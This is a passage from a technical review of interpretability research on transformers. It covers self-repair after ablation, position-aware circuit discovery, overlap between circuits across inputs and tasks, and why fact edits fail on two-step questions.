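If the right answer has a logit of 10, the head has a direct effect of 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, then the first term is +0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The 2 percent change in scale offsets 38 percent of the head's direct effect, even though no other component changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as a rough guide because some individual percentages were extreme and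 they capped them between 0 and 100.

The effect of ablating a head depends on the method. For one head in Pythia-160M, setting the output to zero shrank the normalization divisor on every selected token, while substituting output from other text shrank it on 91 percent of them. Another head had only the normalization layer after it, and setting its output to zero could raise the right answer's logit even on tokens where the head had been helping.

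The other mechanism is erasure, which Rushing and Nanda traced to individual neurons. In Llama-7B, on over 40 percent of the selected tokens, one of the final MLP layer's 11,008 neurons alone made up for at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect. The neurons responsible changed from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for repair on more than 16 percent of the tokens they examined. Rushing and Nanda give no overall share for erasure because many other neurons shift slightly in both directions, and the total would depend heavily on how these were counted.

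### Ablations as doses

An ordinary ablation compares a model with and without a component, so it doesn't show how the later layers change between those two states. In the invented model, B might switch on once A is gone, or its output might rise steadily as A's falls. If the experimenter halved A's output, B could stay at 0 in the first case but would rise to 1 in the second.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) ran this kind of test in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that self-repair is mostly steady dependence, in which some later components oppose an earlier one all the time and ablating the earlier one just ends that opposition. They gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the attribute claimed, and asked whether each was true. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, accounted for a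 little over half of the verdict.

Let a be a core neuron's output on a statement, a′ its output on the partner statement, and m the midpoint between them. If the experimenter sets the output to v, the dose is

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value for the partner statement. The dose therefore measures an ablation relative to how much the neuron's value differs between the two prompts, rather than by its raw size.

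Suppose the neuron outputs 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so that m is 4. Setting the output to zero gives a dose of 2 × 4 / (2 − 6) = −2, which takes the neuron past its value for a false statement. Replacing the output with an overall average of 4 gives the desired dose of 0. But for another pair, with outputs of 6 and 5, the same average gives a dose of −3 because the contrast is smaller. In the real data, average-value ablations gave doses of up to 5.1 in magnitude. A standard ablation therefore gives each prompt a different dose, which the experimenter doesn't choose. This could explain some of the unevenness that Rushing and Nanda found, although Ahmad and colleagues didn't repeat the measurements on general text.

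They then measured how much each of 81 later directions (mostly single neurons) contributed to the verdict at several doses, and fitted a line:

contribution = own part + γλ

A negative slope γ marks a counterweight, whose contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. In Gemma, one counterweight took 1.42 logits off the correct verdict on true statements in the intact model and added 0.47 after a full swap. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at doses in between with a typical error of 9 percent of each direction's range. Curved fits did better still, so the straight line is an approximation. But the response was gradual, and a single deletion couldn't have shown that. (The researchers selected directions that promote or suppress words about truth, so the proportion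 of counterweights says little about how common they are in general.)

They also tested the name-moving circuit by swapping the two name movers in layer 9 and measuring the ten circuit heads in later layers. Seven of the ten responded linearly, and all seven offset the change. One negative name mover had a slope seven times steeper than the next largest, while two of the backup heads had slopes indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that the response comes more from negative heads weakening their opposition than from backup heads replacing the name movers.

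This test left the third name mover free to respond. Gong and colleagues, using different prompts from Wang and colleagues, ablated all three. The backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68 logits, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. When they repeated the ablation but held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, which made the total loss about three times as large. The backups therefore do much of the repair, but their name is misleading because they were already contributing before the ablation. Their contribution also grew as Gong and colleagues removed more of the name movers, which fits a steady dependence on the name movers better than a switch that turns on when they are removed.

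There is independent evidence that layers oppose each other in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream during ordinary runs. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written, especially in the first two thirds of the network, and the reversal grew with the size of the earlier layer's output. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this can't be what happens to the name movers.

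Ahmad and colleagues' argument changes the explanation of self-repair more than the measurements. The logit difference in GPT-2 small survives the loss of the name movers, whether other heads switch on afterward or were already responding. Rushing and Nanda's estimate for normalization also stands. Ahmad and colleagues found that normalization accounted for at most 4.5 percent of the responses they checked, but they swapped values rather than deleting them, and they say the result doesn't carry over to deletions. They also don't rule out components that are dormant until an ablation.

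An ablation might also disrupt later layers simply because it is a large change. To check this in image classifiers, Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, compared real ablations with scrambled changes of the same size at the same place. For single blocks of MambaVision, the two did almost equal damage, so the damage from removing one block revealed little about what that block computed. In another classifier, DeiT-Small, real ablations reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points more than scrambled changes did. But removing all of MambaVision's blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times the total damage of removing each block alone, and the damage from scrambled changes of matched size compounded far less. The blocks' ability to compensate for one another evidently depended on what they computed.

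Gong and colleagues found the same in GPT-2 small. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they picked the 16 whose removal disturbed the model about as much as removing the name movers. Removing these sets didn't expose the backup heads. The size of the disturbance can't explain why the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

### Searching again after the ablation

A circuit found by ablation describes the intact model. If ablating a head in layer 9 ruins a behaviour, the later layers couldn't make up for the loss, and the head was necessary on those prompts. If the ablation does little damage, the head may be unimportant or later layers may be compensating for its loss, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these cases. Wang and colleagues saw this with MLP layers as well. The model still did the task well when any one of them after the first was ablated,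 but it failed completely when all of them were ablated together.

Rushing and Nanda think that this rarely undermines a circuit analysis, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and still stand out after partial repair. That seems right for explaining how the intact model works, but it is less reassuring for deleting the circuit, since the components that matter afterwards may be outside it.

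The obvious remedy is to remove the circuit and search again. Gong and colleagues rank every remaining head by how much more damage its ablation does once the name movers are gone. Their method ranked a random backup head above a random other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model and 50 percent for guessing. It worked less well where nobody had mapped the backups in advance. Across four kinds of circuit, its scores correlated only weakly with measured repair (average rank correlation 0.12). In eight other models, however, the heads it picked completed a circuit for continuing repeated text better than random heads did.

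*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* reports finding no compact replacement after removing the animacy circuit from each of four models, but notes that a larger, more spread-out backup could have escaped the search. Rushing and Nanda observe informally that some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to be repaired.

GPT-2 small would still complete these sentences almost as well if someone deleted its three name movers. It would need no further training to do so, unlike models in which erased knowledge returns only after someone changes the weights again. Removing the behaviour would require deleting the backups too, then testing whether other parts of the model replace them.

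None of these studies measured self-repair for a broad capability. The closest evidence is the five-head result from Bair and colleagues. The later layers in their models could recompute, so the drop of up to 60 percent is what remained after any repair. Self-repair evidently didn't save most of the performance in the worst-hit cases, but it may partly explain why the rest survived.

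## The same circuit measured at each token position

The manual analysis of the name-moving circuit in GPT-2 small tracked the token positions at which its heads act. Most automatic searches instead give each connection between two components one score for the whole prompt, as if the connection had the same effect at every token. Haklay and colleagues showed that this distorts the ranking of connections and makes circuits larger than they need to be. It is less clear whether it also misrepresents what a model computes, because circuits that look different are sometimes interchangeable.

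### Scoring a connection

A connection in a circuit runs from a component u, which writes to the residual stream, to a later component v, which reads from it. Patching measures the connection's importance exactly by giving v the output that u produces on an altered prompt, leaving everything else alone, and recording how much the score M changes. Each connection needs a separate run. When each token position is counted separately, a prompt from the name-moving task has about 590,000 connections in GPT-2 small and about 26 million in Llama-3-8B.

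Edge attribution patching ("edge" is the usual term for a connection in a graph) estimates all these effects together:

effect of patching u → v ≈ (z′ − z) · ∇M

Here z is u's output on the original prompt and z′ is its output on the altered one. The gradient ∇M lists how fast M changes as each number in v's input changes. The dot means multiplying the change in u's output by the gradient, entry by entry, and adding the products. If u's output changes by (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2), the score is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.2) = 1.2, so patching this connection should raise M by about 1.2. A score far from zero in either direction marks an important connection. The score is approximate because the formula assumes that M changes in proportion to the change in v's input.

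### Errors from adding up positions

A connection has a separate score at each token position, and automatic searches commonly add these scores together. This can go wrong, as an invented four-token prompt shows.

| Connection | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Sum | Sum without signs | Largest without sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +100 | −98 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 198 | 100 |
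| B | +30 | +30 | +30 | +30 | 120 | 120 | 30 |
| C | 0 | 0 | +90 | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Connection A has the largest effect at any single position, but the search misses it because its two scores have opposite signs and cancel when added. Haklay and colleagues call this cancellation. Adding the scores without their signs recovers A, but still ranks B above C, even though B has only a small effect at each position and C has a large effect at one. They call this overestimation. Ranking by the largest single score puts A first, C second and B last.

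In GPT-2 small on the name-moving task, dropping the signs of a connection's scores before adding them up across positions changed 17.1 percent of the connections in the top 1 percent. In a control that kept the method the same but used different subsets of the prompts, only 3.9 percent changed. Replacing the unsigned sum with the largest single score changed 17.5 percent, against 3.6 percent in the control. In the top 10 percent of connections, both figures were about 12 percent, with controls just above 2 percent. So about one in six of the highest-ranked connections depends on how the search treats positions.

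The plain sum is more useful for deciding whether to delete a connection's weights, because deletion acts at all positions at once and the formula estimates the effect of patching a connection everywhere as the sum of its scores. Cutting A everywhere would barely change M on this prompt because A's scores cancel, but they may not cancel on other prompts. If a reworded question uses A only as position 1 does here, the same cut changes M by 100, which can't be predicted from the summed score on this prompt.

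### Circuits with positions

To treat positions separately, Haklay and colleagues also had to score connections between positions, which run through the queries, keys and values of attention heads. The formula above doesn't cover these connections. The new method, position-aware edge attribution patching, swaps one query, key or value for its counterpart from the altered prompt, recomputes the head's output, and multiplies the change by the gradient. It then builds the circuit backwards from the model's output at the last token. At each step it adds the strongest connection leading into the circuit, and at the end it discards anything with no path back to the prompt.

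Measuring a circuit at each token position works directly if every prompt has the same number of tokens and each position always has the same role. Most datasets aren't like that, so Haklay and colleagues introduced schemas, which divide prompts into labelled spans. In a set of prompts about how long events lasted, "war" and "Black Plague" would both be labelled as the subject, although "Black Plague" is longer. The method adds up a connection's scores within each span, averages the totals over all prompts, and builds one circuit over the spans.

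A language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) can write the schemas and apply them. The results improved when it also received information about which tokens most influenced the model under study. One task uses prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a later year. Claude originally put all four digits of the starting year in one span, but with the extra information it separated the century from the last two digits, as a human-designed schema did. Small circuits then became more faithful, as would be expected, because the method still adds up scores within a span and a span that mixes two roles can reintroduce the earlier errors.

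Haklay and colleagues compared circuits with and without positions by how often the circuit's top answer matched the full model's.

- On the task about years, in GPT-2 small, position-aware circuits were about as faithful as ordinary ones with orders of magnitude fewer connections.
- On the name-moving task, they reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes in both GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B. Automatic schemas did about as well as human ones.
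- The third task, in Llama-3-8B, was about gender bias. After "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", the model has to say whom "she" refers to. On prompts of this type it chose the stereotyped answer (here, the nurse) 65 percent of the time. The researchers looked for the circuit behind these wrong answers, and position-aware circuits were again smaller.

Small bias circuits often favoured the correct answer, and the bias appeared only as the circuits included more connections. Haklay and colleagues suggest that some components push towards both answers at once. If so, it would be hard to remove the bias without damaging the ability to work out who "she" is.

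Part of the reduction in size is automatic, because a circuit that ignores positions has to include each chosen connection at every position. The comparison also tests only whether a circuit is enough for the task. Nobody removed these circuits from the full model to see what the model could still do. The method requires the spans to come in the same order in every prompt, so the name-moving prompts had to be split into two sets, depending on which name came first.

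### Different circuits for the same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to read too much into differences between circuits. In its main copying task, a model reads five unrelated words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five again, and must produce the target. The rule is the same in all five conditions, but four draw their words from different frequency bands and the fifth mixes the bands. The researchers found circuits with ACDC, a search that tries removing connections one after another and keeps those whose removal noticeably shifts the model's output. Running it three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, gave 75 circuits.

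In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average only 37 percent of their combined connections. But two circuits from the same band shared only 39 percent, so most of the variation came from the search itself. Word frequency had a small but statistically reliable effect in all five models.

To test whether this difference mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that all five conditions shared and added those that the search had found for only one condition. These additions improved accuracy on the other conditions 81 to 97 percent as much as on their own, which suggests that they were not specialized mainly for one kind of word. Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 percent of a full circuit's performance in every model but the smallest. A second task, choosing between "is" and "are", gave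 similar results.

To check that the test could detect specialization where it existed, they also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from a memorized table, depending on a cue at the start. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different groups of components. In those six, circuits for different rules overlapped by 21 percent, while circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79 percent. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

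However, ACDC ignores positions, which could have biased the main result. If a model used one connection at position 3 for rare words and at position 5 for common ones, a circuit found with rare words would include it at both positions, so it would also work for common words. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge this and ran a partial check. They computed attribution scores separately for each of the five positions where the original and altered prompts differ, and compared how each shared connection's score was spread over them. On a scale where 1 means an identical spread, pairs of circuits from the same band averaged 0.981 to 0.995, depending on the model, and pairs from different bands averaged 0.978 to 0.990. The gap of 0.002 to 0.006 was too consistent to be chance, but it means that only one or two percent of the attribution moved between positions.

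This doesn't contradict Haklay and colleagues, who compared positions within a prompt, not different kinds of input. A connection can matter at one position and hardly at all at the next, and that pattern can be the same for rare and common words. The copying task also allows less cancellation, because 64 to 74 percent of the attribution falls on the last position. Opposite signs cancelled only 7 to 13 percent of the total. That figure isn't comparable to the 17.1 percent from GPT-2 small, which measures changes in a ranking. The name-moving task depends on several positions with different roles, so summing across positions loses more.

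Pooling positions probably produces an untidy circuit more often than it leads to a false conclusion about whether two circuits do the same thing. Settling this would require restricting each circuit to the positions where the search found it, then testing it on other kinds of input. Bayat Makou and colleagues leave that for future work.

### Counting words and counting objects in a picture

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) came close to that experiment with models that read both text and images. These models turn an image into a series of vectors that occupy token positions, just as words do. The researchers wrote a text version and an image version of each of five tasks. In one task, the model gets either a list such as "car flower banana" or a picture of the same objects, and has to answer how many bananas there are. They looked for circuits in three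 models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and kept the smallest circuits with a faithfulness above 80 percent.

The study divided each circuit into parts by token position and measured how much the text and image versions of each part overlapped, correcting for chance. It then swapped one part at a time between the two versions, for example by running the text task with the image circuit's components at the question tokens.

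| Positions | Overlap between text and image circuits | Result of swapping that part |
|---|---|---|
| The list or the image | Close to 0 | No better than random components |
| The question | 12 percent | Faithfulness stays high |
| The last token | 38 percent | Faithfulness stays high |

In the middle row, surprisingly, the two circuits use mostly different components to process the question, even though its words are the same in both versions. Either set of components also works for the other task. Because this swap kept the positions matched, it supports Bayat Makou and colleagues on the point their own method couldn't test, though for different tasks and models.

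The text and image circuits do differ at the token positions of the list or image itself. Nikankin and colleagues found that the vectors for an image gradually come to resemble those for the matching text, but mostly in later layers, after information from the image has already passed to the positions that follow. Copying the later-layer vectors back into earlier layers raised accuracy on the image tasks by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about a third of the gap with the text tasks.

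A developer who locates an ability using text prompts could therefore miss much of what the model uses for images. Nikankin and colleagues didn't delete anything from the full models, so nobody knows how well the models would count objects in pictures without the text circuit. But the text and image circuits have almost no overlap at the list and image tokens, so it's risky to assume that deleting one would remove the ability for both kinds of input.

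### Overlap between inputs and between tasks

Removing an ability by deleting its circuit also requires that the model use the same circuit on untested inputs and that other abilities not depend on it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measured both in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks included addition, Boolean logic, the name-moving task and school science questions. These are closer to capabilities than single facts are, although every answer is short.

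For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the highest-scoring 10 percent of components as that example's circuit. The task's circuit was the set of components that appeared in at least half of these circuits. They did this once with whole attention heads and MLP layers and once with individual MLP neurons. They then set each task's circuit to zero and compared the damage to its own task with the damage to the other five. The table gives the results for a version of edge attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

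| | Heads and MLP layers | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6 percent | 3.9 percent |
| Extra accuracy lost when ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Whole components are stable across examples, but they aren't specific to a task. Ablating the addition circuit hurt performance on science questions about as much as ablating the science-question circuit did. Ablating a task's neurons mostly hurts that task, but almost none of the neurons that matter for one example are in the set that recurs across examples. A second scoring method gave the same contrast, with gaps of 5.4 and 26.8 points. In one of the models, Li and Subramani also tried sparse autoencoder features, which are directions in the activations, found by a separately trained network, that are each active on few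 inputs. These were as specific as neurons and only slightly more stable.

MLP layers account for much of the overlap between tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. The other three were attention heads, one of which mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the task. Unsurprisingly, deleting an entire MLP layer damages several abilities.

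Li and Subramani also summed scores over positions, so two tasks' circuits would overlap even if the tasks used the same MLP layer at different tokens and for different purposes. Separating the positions could make the circuits look more distinct, but it wouldn't make deleting the layer any safer.

The circuit found depends on the scoring method too. Two methods applied to the same task gave circuits of whole components that overlapped by 23 percent, while one method applied to two different tasks gave circuits that overlapped by 56 percent. Changing the method could therefore alter a developer's list of components to remove more than changing the ability being removed.

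This seems to conflict with Bair and colleagues' finding that removing five attention heads left unrelated tasks mostly intact. Heads may be more specialized than MLP layers. Bair and colleagues removed only heads, while Li and Subramani's circuits contain many MLP layers, which made up over 90 percent of the circuit in the two Gemma models. But the two studies also used different models, tasks and selection methods, which could also explain the difference.

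When Bayat Makou and colleagues cut any one of their 75 copying circuits out of the full model, copying accuracy fell to 0.5 percent or less. The circuits differed a good deal but shared a core, which may be why removing any one of them disabled copying. GPT-2 small, by contrast, still produced the right name after losing its three name movers. However, each copying circuit contained about 3 to 31 percent of its model's connections, and the researchers didn't measure what other abilities the models lost.

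Li and Subramani tried to reduce such side effects by ablating only the components that were in one task's circuit but not in another's. For most tasks this didn't help, because the ablation harmed other tasks at least as much as the target task. The exception was addition, where ablating the components exclusive to its circuit removed 95 percent of the models' accuracy on addition, but also 25 percent on the other tasks.

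## Facts edited for direct questions but not for two-step questions

An edit to a single fact can also work for direct questions but fail for two-step questions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, give the example of an edit that changes Spain's capital from Madrid to Hartford. The edited model answers "Hartford" when asked for the capital of Spain, but still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of Pablo Picasso's country of citizenship.

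The Picasso question takes two steps, from Picasso to Spain and from Spain to its capital. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and they call Spain the bridge entity because it connects the two facts. Spain isn't named in the question, so the model has to identify it before looking up the capital. Zhang and colleagues argue that this lookup happens in a different place than it does for a direct question. For a direct question, the model looks up the capital at the token "Spain", in shallow (early) MLP layers. For the Picasso question, it looks up the same fact at the last token, in deeper MLP layers. Editing methods usually change only the shallow layers, so the deeper ones still supply "Madrid".

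If this is right, a model can hold two copies of a fact, and tracing a direct question will find only one of them. There is good evidence that a fact can reach the answer by more than one route, but much less agreement about which layers each route uses.

### The second step in GPT-J

Zhang and colleagues studied the 28-layer GPT-J, using facts it had already learned. Their questions came from MQuAKE, a benchmark that Zhong, Wu and colleagues published in 2023. The benchmark has over 3,000 questions, each with two to four steps and one or more edits that should change the answer.

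They first read next-word probabilities from the residual stream at the last token after every layer, much as Benz and colleagues did, to see where each entity appears. On two-step questions, the bridge entity's probability peaked at layers 15 to 17 and the final answer's at layers 21 to 24. On direct questions, the subject had no such peak. They rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1, so the peaks show where "Spain" and "Madrid" are strongest but not how strong they are.

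They then tested whether the model uses the bridge entity by changing the residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time, so that it no longer favoured "Spain". They tried to leave the scores of other words unchanged. The probability of the right answer fell after changes at layers 17 to 19. Suppressing an unrelated word had no significant effect at any layer. The same test on MLP layers showed an effect at layers 17 to 21, but this is weaker evidence because they measured the answer's probability in the altered layer's output, not at the end of the model.

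The clearest result came from editing layers 3 to 8 with PMET, a successor to ROME and MEMIT. The edited model answered 64.3 percent of two-step questions correctly when the edited fact was the first step ("the mayor of the capital city of Spain"), but only 2.9 percent when it was the second ("the capital city of the country where Barcelona is located"), with about 300 questions of each kind. Before editing, the model had given the original answers to 50.6 and 41.7 percent of these questions, respectively, so the second kind wasn't much harder to begin with.

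### Editing at both depths

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, IFMET, edits each fact twice. The first edit is the usual one, which changes layers 3 to 8 using a direct prompt. The second changes layers 16 to 20 at the last token, using two-step prompts that end in the same fact.

Across MQuAKE, this raised the share of correct answers from 11.2 to 23.0 percent when the model answered immediately, and from 17.0 to 31.0 percent when it wrote out its reasoning first. The gain was largest on questions where the edited facts came at the end of the chain, where the share of correct immediate answers rose from 6.5 to 33.4 percent.

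Two-step prompts did not help when Zhang and colleagues used them to edit shallow layers, so practice on such prompts alone does not explain the improvement. On a smaller set of questions, PMET alone scored 15.9 percent, compared with 15.1 with two-step prompts in shallow layers and 17.7 with direct prompts in deep layers. The full method, which uses two-step prompts in deep layers, scored 28.4. Llama 2 7B showed the same pattern. The edit therefore has to be at the right depth and match the form in which the question arrives there.

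PMET's low score with written reasoning doesn't fit the explanation very well. Once a model writes "Picasso was a citizen of Spain", the second step becomes a direct question, so the ordinary shallow edit should be enough. But PMET still scored only 11.9 percent with written reasoning on questions where the edited facts came last. GPT-J may be bad at using written reasoning, which barely helped the unedited model either.

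IFMET also falls far short of fully replacing the old fact. When answering immediately, the original model gave the old answer to 39.6 percent of the questions, compared with 30.0 percent after PMET and 23.1 percent after IFMET. Editing both depths therefore removed less than half of the old answers, and it disturbed more facts about similar subjects.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, tested the effect of depth more directly by making the same kind of ROME edit at different layers of GPT-J. The middle columns of the table give the percentage of two-step questions the edited model answered correctly. The last column comes from a separate test and gives the percentage of prompts about similar subjects on which the model still preferred the original fact.

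| Edited layers | Edited fact is the first step | Edited fact is the second step | Similar subjects unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 76.3 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 6.7 | 69.3 |
| 15 | 14.2 | 8.9 | 65.6 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 65.6 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 17.0 |

As the edit moved deeper, the model used the edited fact less successfully as the first step of a question and more successfully as the second. The second-step rise from 3.9 to 10.0 percent is more impressive than it looks, because deep edits work less well when questions are reworded. The model answered 79.7 percent of reworded direct questions about these facts with the edit at layer 5, but only 28.1 percent with the edit at layer 20. He and colleagues attribute the drop to the key that ROME uses to recognize the subject, which varies more with the wording in deeper layers.

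The depth of the edit seemed to make almost no difference when Hase and colleagues tested ROME on the prompts it edits, but it matters a great deal when the model has to combine the edited fact with another one.

Copying the edit into six layers gave the best two-step results but damaged the model. Its text became repetitive, and many unrelated facts changed. The edit also made the inserted answer so likely that it displaced other answers. When the edited fact was the first step, the correct final answer would have ranked first in 52 cases if the edited fact's own answer had been excluded. In 29 of those cases, the model gave that intermediate answer instead.

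### Why a single pass may need two copies

A transformer runs its layers in order, once per token it produces. If it doesn't compute "Spain" until layer 17, it can't go back to layer 5 to retrieve the capital, so a later layer must also store the capital.

Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, turned this argument into a measurement. Take the question "Who is Bob's boss's best friend?" and let f be a table that gives every person's boss, best friend and so on. An ordinary computer program would use the table twice:

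answer = f(f(Bob, boss), best friend)

A transformer can't reuse a table from an earlier layer in this way. It may need one table, f₁, in its early layers and a second table with the same contents, f₂, in its later ones:

answer = f₂(f₁(Bob, boss), best friend)

It could also memorize the answer to every two-step question separately. These options need very different amounts of storage. With N people and R kinds of relation, naming one person takes log₂N bits, so the tables take:

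- one reusable table: N × R × log₂N bits
- two copies of the table: 2 × N × R × log₂N bits
- every two-step answer: N × R² × log₂N bits

For 1,000 people and 17 relations, that is roughly 170,000, 340,000 and 2.9 million bits. Earlier work estimated that a well-trained transformer can store about 2 bits per parameter. If that is right, we can infer which method a model uses from how much it learns at a given size.

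Johnston and colleagues trained small models, with 250,000 to 15 million parameters, on invented profiles of 1,000 to 250,000 people. When the models had to answer two-step questions immediately, the results best matched a model that stores two copies of the facts. When they could write down the intermediate name first, the results were closer to those expected from one reusable table. That makes sense, because a written name goes back in at the first layer, where the original table is available again.

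The storage figures are rough. On direct questions, the models stored about 1.6 bits per parameter, not 2, and the two-step results followed curves where the theory predicts a straight line. The tests on new questions are more convincing. Johnston and colleagues removed from the training data every two-step question that used certain facts in a particular position, but kept the direct questions about them. The models could answer the direct questions but couldn't use the facts in the missing position, as expected if each position has its own table. However, simple classifiers trained to find the intermediate name in the activations did no better on these models than on models that had merely memorized answers. That there are two copies is therefore an inference from behaviour and storage, and nobody has found them inside these models.

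Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, looked inside a similar model, which had eight layers and was trained on artificial facts. It learned every fact but failed on new two-step questions whose second fact had appeared in training only as a direct question. On direct questions, it found the answer by layer 5, and the later layers did little more than convert that answer into output, so they had never needed to learn how to look up the second fact.

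The researchers then trained a version in which the top four layers shared their weights with the bottom four, so that the same layers ran twice. This model could use one stored copy of a fact for both steps, and it succeeded on every kind of two-step question that the original had failed. That result is hard to explain if the original model's only problem was missing knowledge.

### Moving a late result back to an earlier layer

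In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the same limitation in six ordinary language models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. They built 82,020 questions from the Wikidata database, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They excluded questions that a model could answer without the song's title or without the word "performer", since the model might be guessing from the rest.

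The researchers used a method called Patchscopes, which copies an activation into a separate prompt that gets the model to name and describe what it represents. The model could often name John Lennon from early-layer activations at the end of "Imagine". Yoko Ono became readable at the last token, usually in later layers. For questions that the 40-layer Llama 2 13B answered correctly, the bridge entity became readable at about layer 8 on average, and the answer at about layer 17. Depending on the model, the bridge entity was readable at the end of the song title in 46 to 75 percent of correctly answered questions.

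Biran and colleagues suspected that models sometimes fail because they find Lennon too late, at a depth where the remaining layers don't contain his spouse. They tested this with back-patching, on questions where the model knew both facts but couldn't combine them:

1. Run the question and save the activation at one token in a later layer.
2. Run the same question again, but write the saved activation into an earlier layer at the same token.
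3. Let the model continue normally from there.

This lets the model use its earlier layers again. At least one choice of layers produced the right answer for 32 to 66 percent of the failed questions, depending on the model and the token. Llama 2 13B had the lowest rate and Pythia 6.9B the highest, and the rate in Llama 3 70B was about 57 percent. No weights changed, so the model already contained what it needed to answer these questions.

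These rates come from a lenient test, though, because a question counted as a success if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs in which the saved activation comes from a later layer, so some successes may be luck. Nobody can choose the right pair without knowing the answer, and Biran and colleagues present back-patching as an analysis, not as a practical way to improve a model.

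Their other measurements only partly support the idea that the bridge entity comes too late. It appeared later in failed questions than in successful ones in four of the six models, but slightly earlier in the other two. There is also a complication at the last token. Zhang and colleagues found that "Spain" peaks there before "Madrid" in GPT-J. In three of Biran and colleagues' six models, the answer became readable at the last token slightly earlier, on average, than the bridge entity did. (The averages come from different sets of questions, since the two entities weren't always both readable.)

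### Answers that appear before the intermediate steps

The order is less regular on longer questions. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE questions with up to four steps. They looked mainly at questions where the model got both the final answer and every individual fact right.

On two-step questions, the averages followed the expected order. In Llama, the bridge entity became readable at the subject around layer 5, and the answer at the last token around layer 10. But on four-step questions, the answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate entity at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion.

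| Steps in the question | Questions where both entities were readable | Answer readable before the first intermediate entity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37.2 percent |
| 3 | 185 | 46.0 percent |
| 4 | 116 | 69.8 percent |

More than a third of the two-step questions don't follow the order that the averages suggest, so averages over many questions can hide a lot of variation.

The evidence from GPT-J is weaker. On its 42 four-step questions, the answer appeared at layer 9.5 on average, well after the first intermediate entity at 5.4. Patchscopes is also unreliable in early layers, where its nearly random output can happen to include a common country or city. Liu and colleagues tried two filters to remove such text, which reduced the 1.4-layer gap on Llama's four-step questions to 0.2 and 0.8 layers. The inversion remained with both filters, but the averages hardly establish a precise order.

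Liu and colleagues suggest that the model forms a rough guess at the answer from the wording of the question, at the last token and in early layers, while the step-by-step lookup happens elsewhere. Deeper attention layers then pick out the answer. To test whether the guess matters, they corrupted early activations at the last few tokens and at the subject. In GPT-J, corrupting the last few tokens lowered the probability of the right answer more than corrupting the subject did. In Llama, it had a much smaller effect than corrupting the subject. The early answer therefore had the least influence in the model where the inversion was clearest. An answer that is readable in an early layer may contribute little to the model's final output.

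They think back-patching works because it strengthens this early guess, not because it gives the model time for another lookup. The success rates alone don't show which explanation is correct.

### Facts in the right order that still don't combine

If two-step questions fail because the second fact comes too early in the network, putting the facts in the right order should help. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tried this. They trained models on invented facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in a city called Showing, and asked where Russ's spouse was born. The training data included two-step questions about 450 such chains. The test used 243 other chains, for which the models had seen only the separate facts.

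Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the intermediate step, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. This is surprising if the only obstacle is the order in which the facts are stored across layers, because facts at random depths would be in the right order about half the time.

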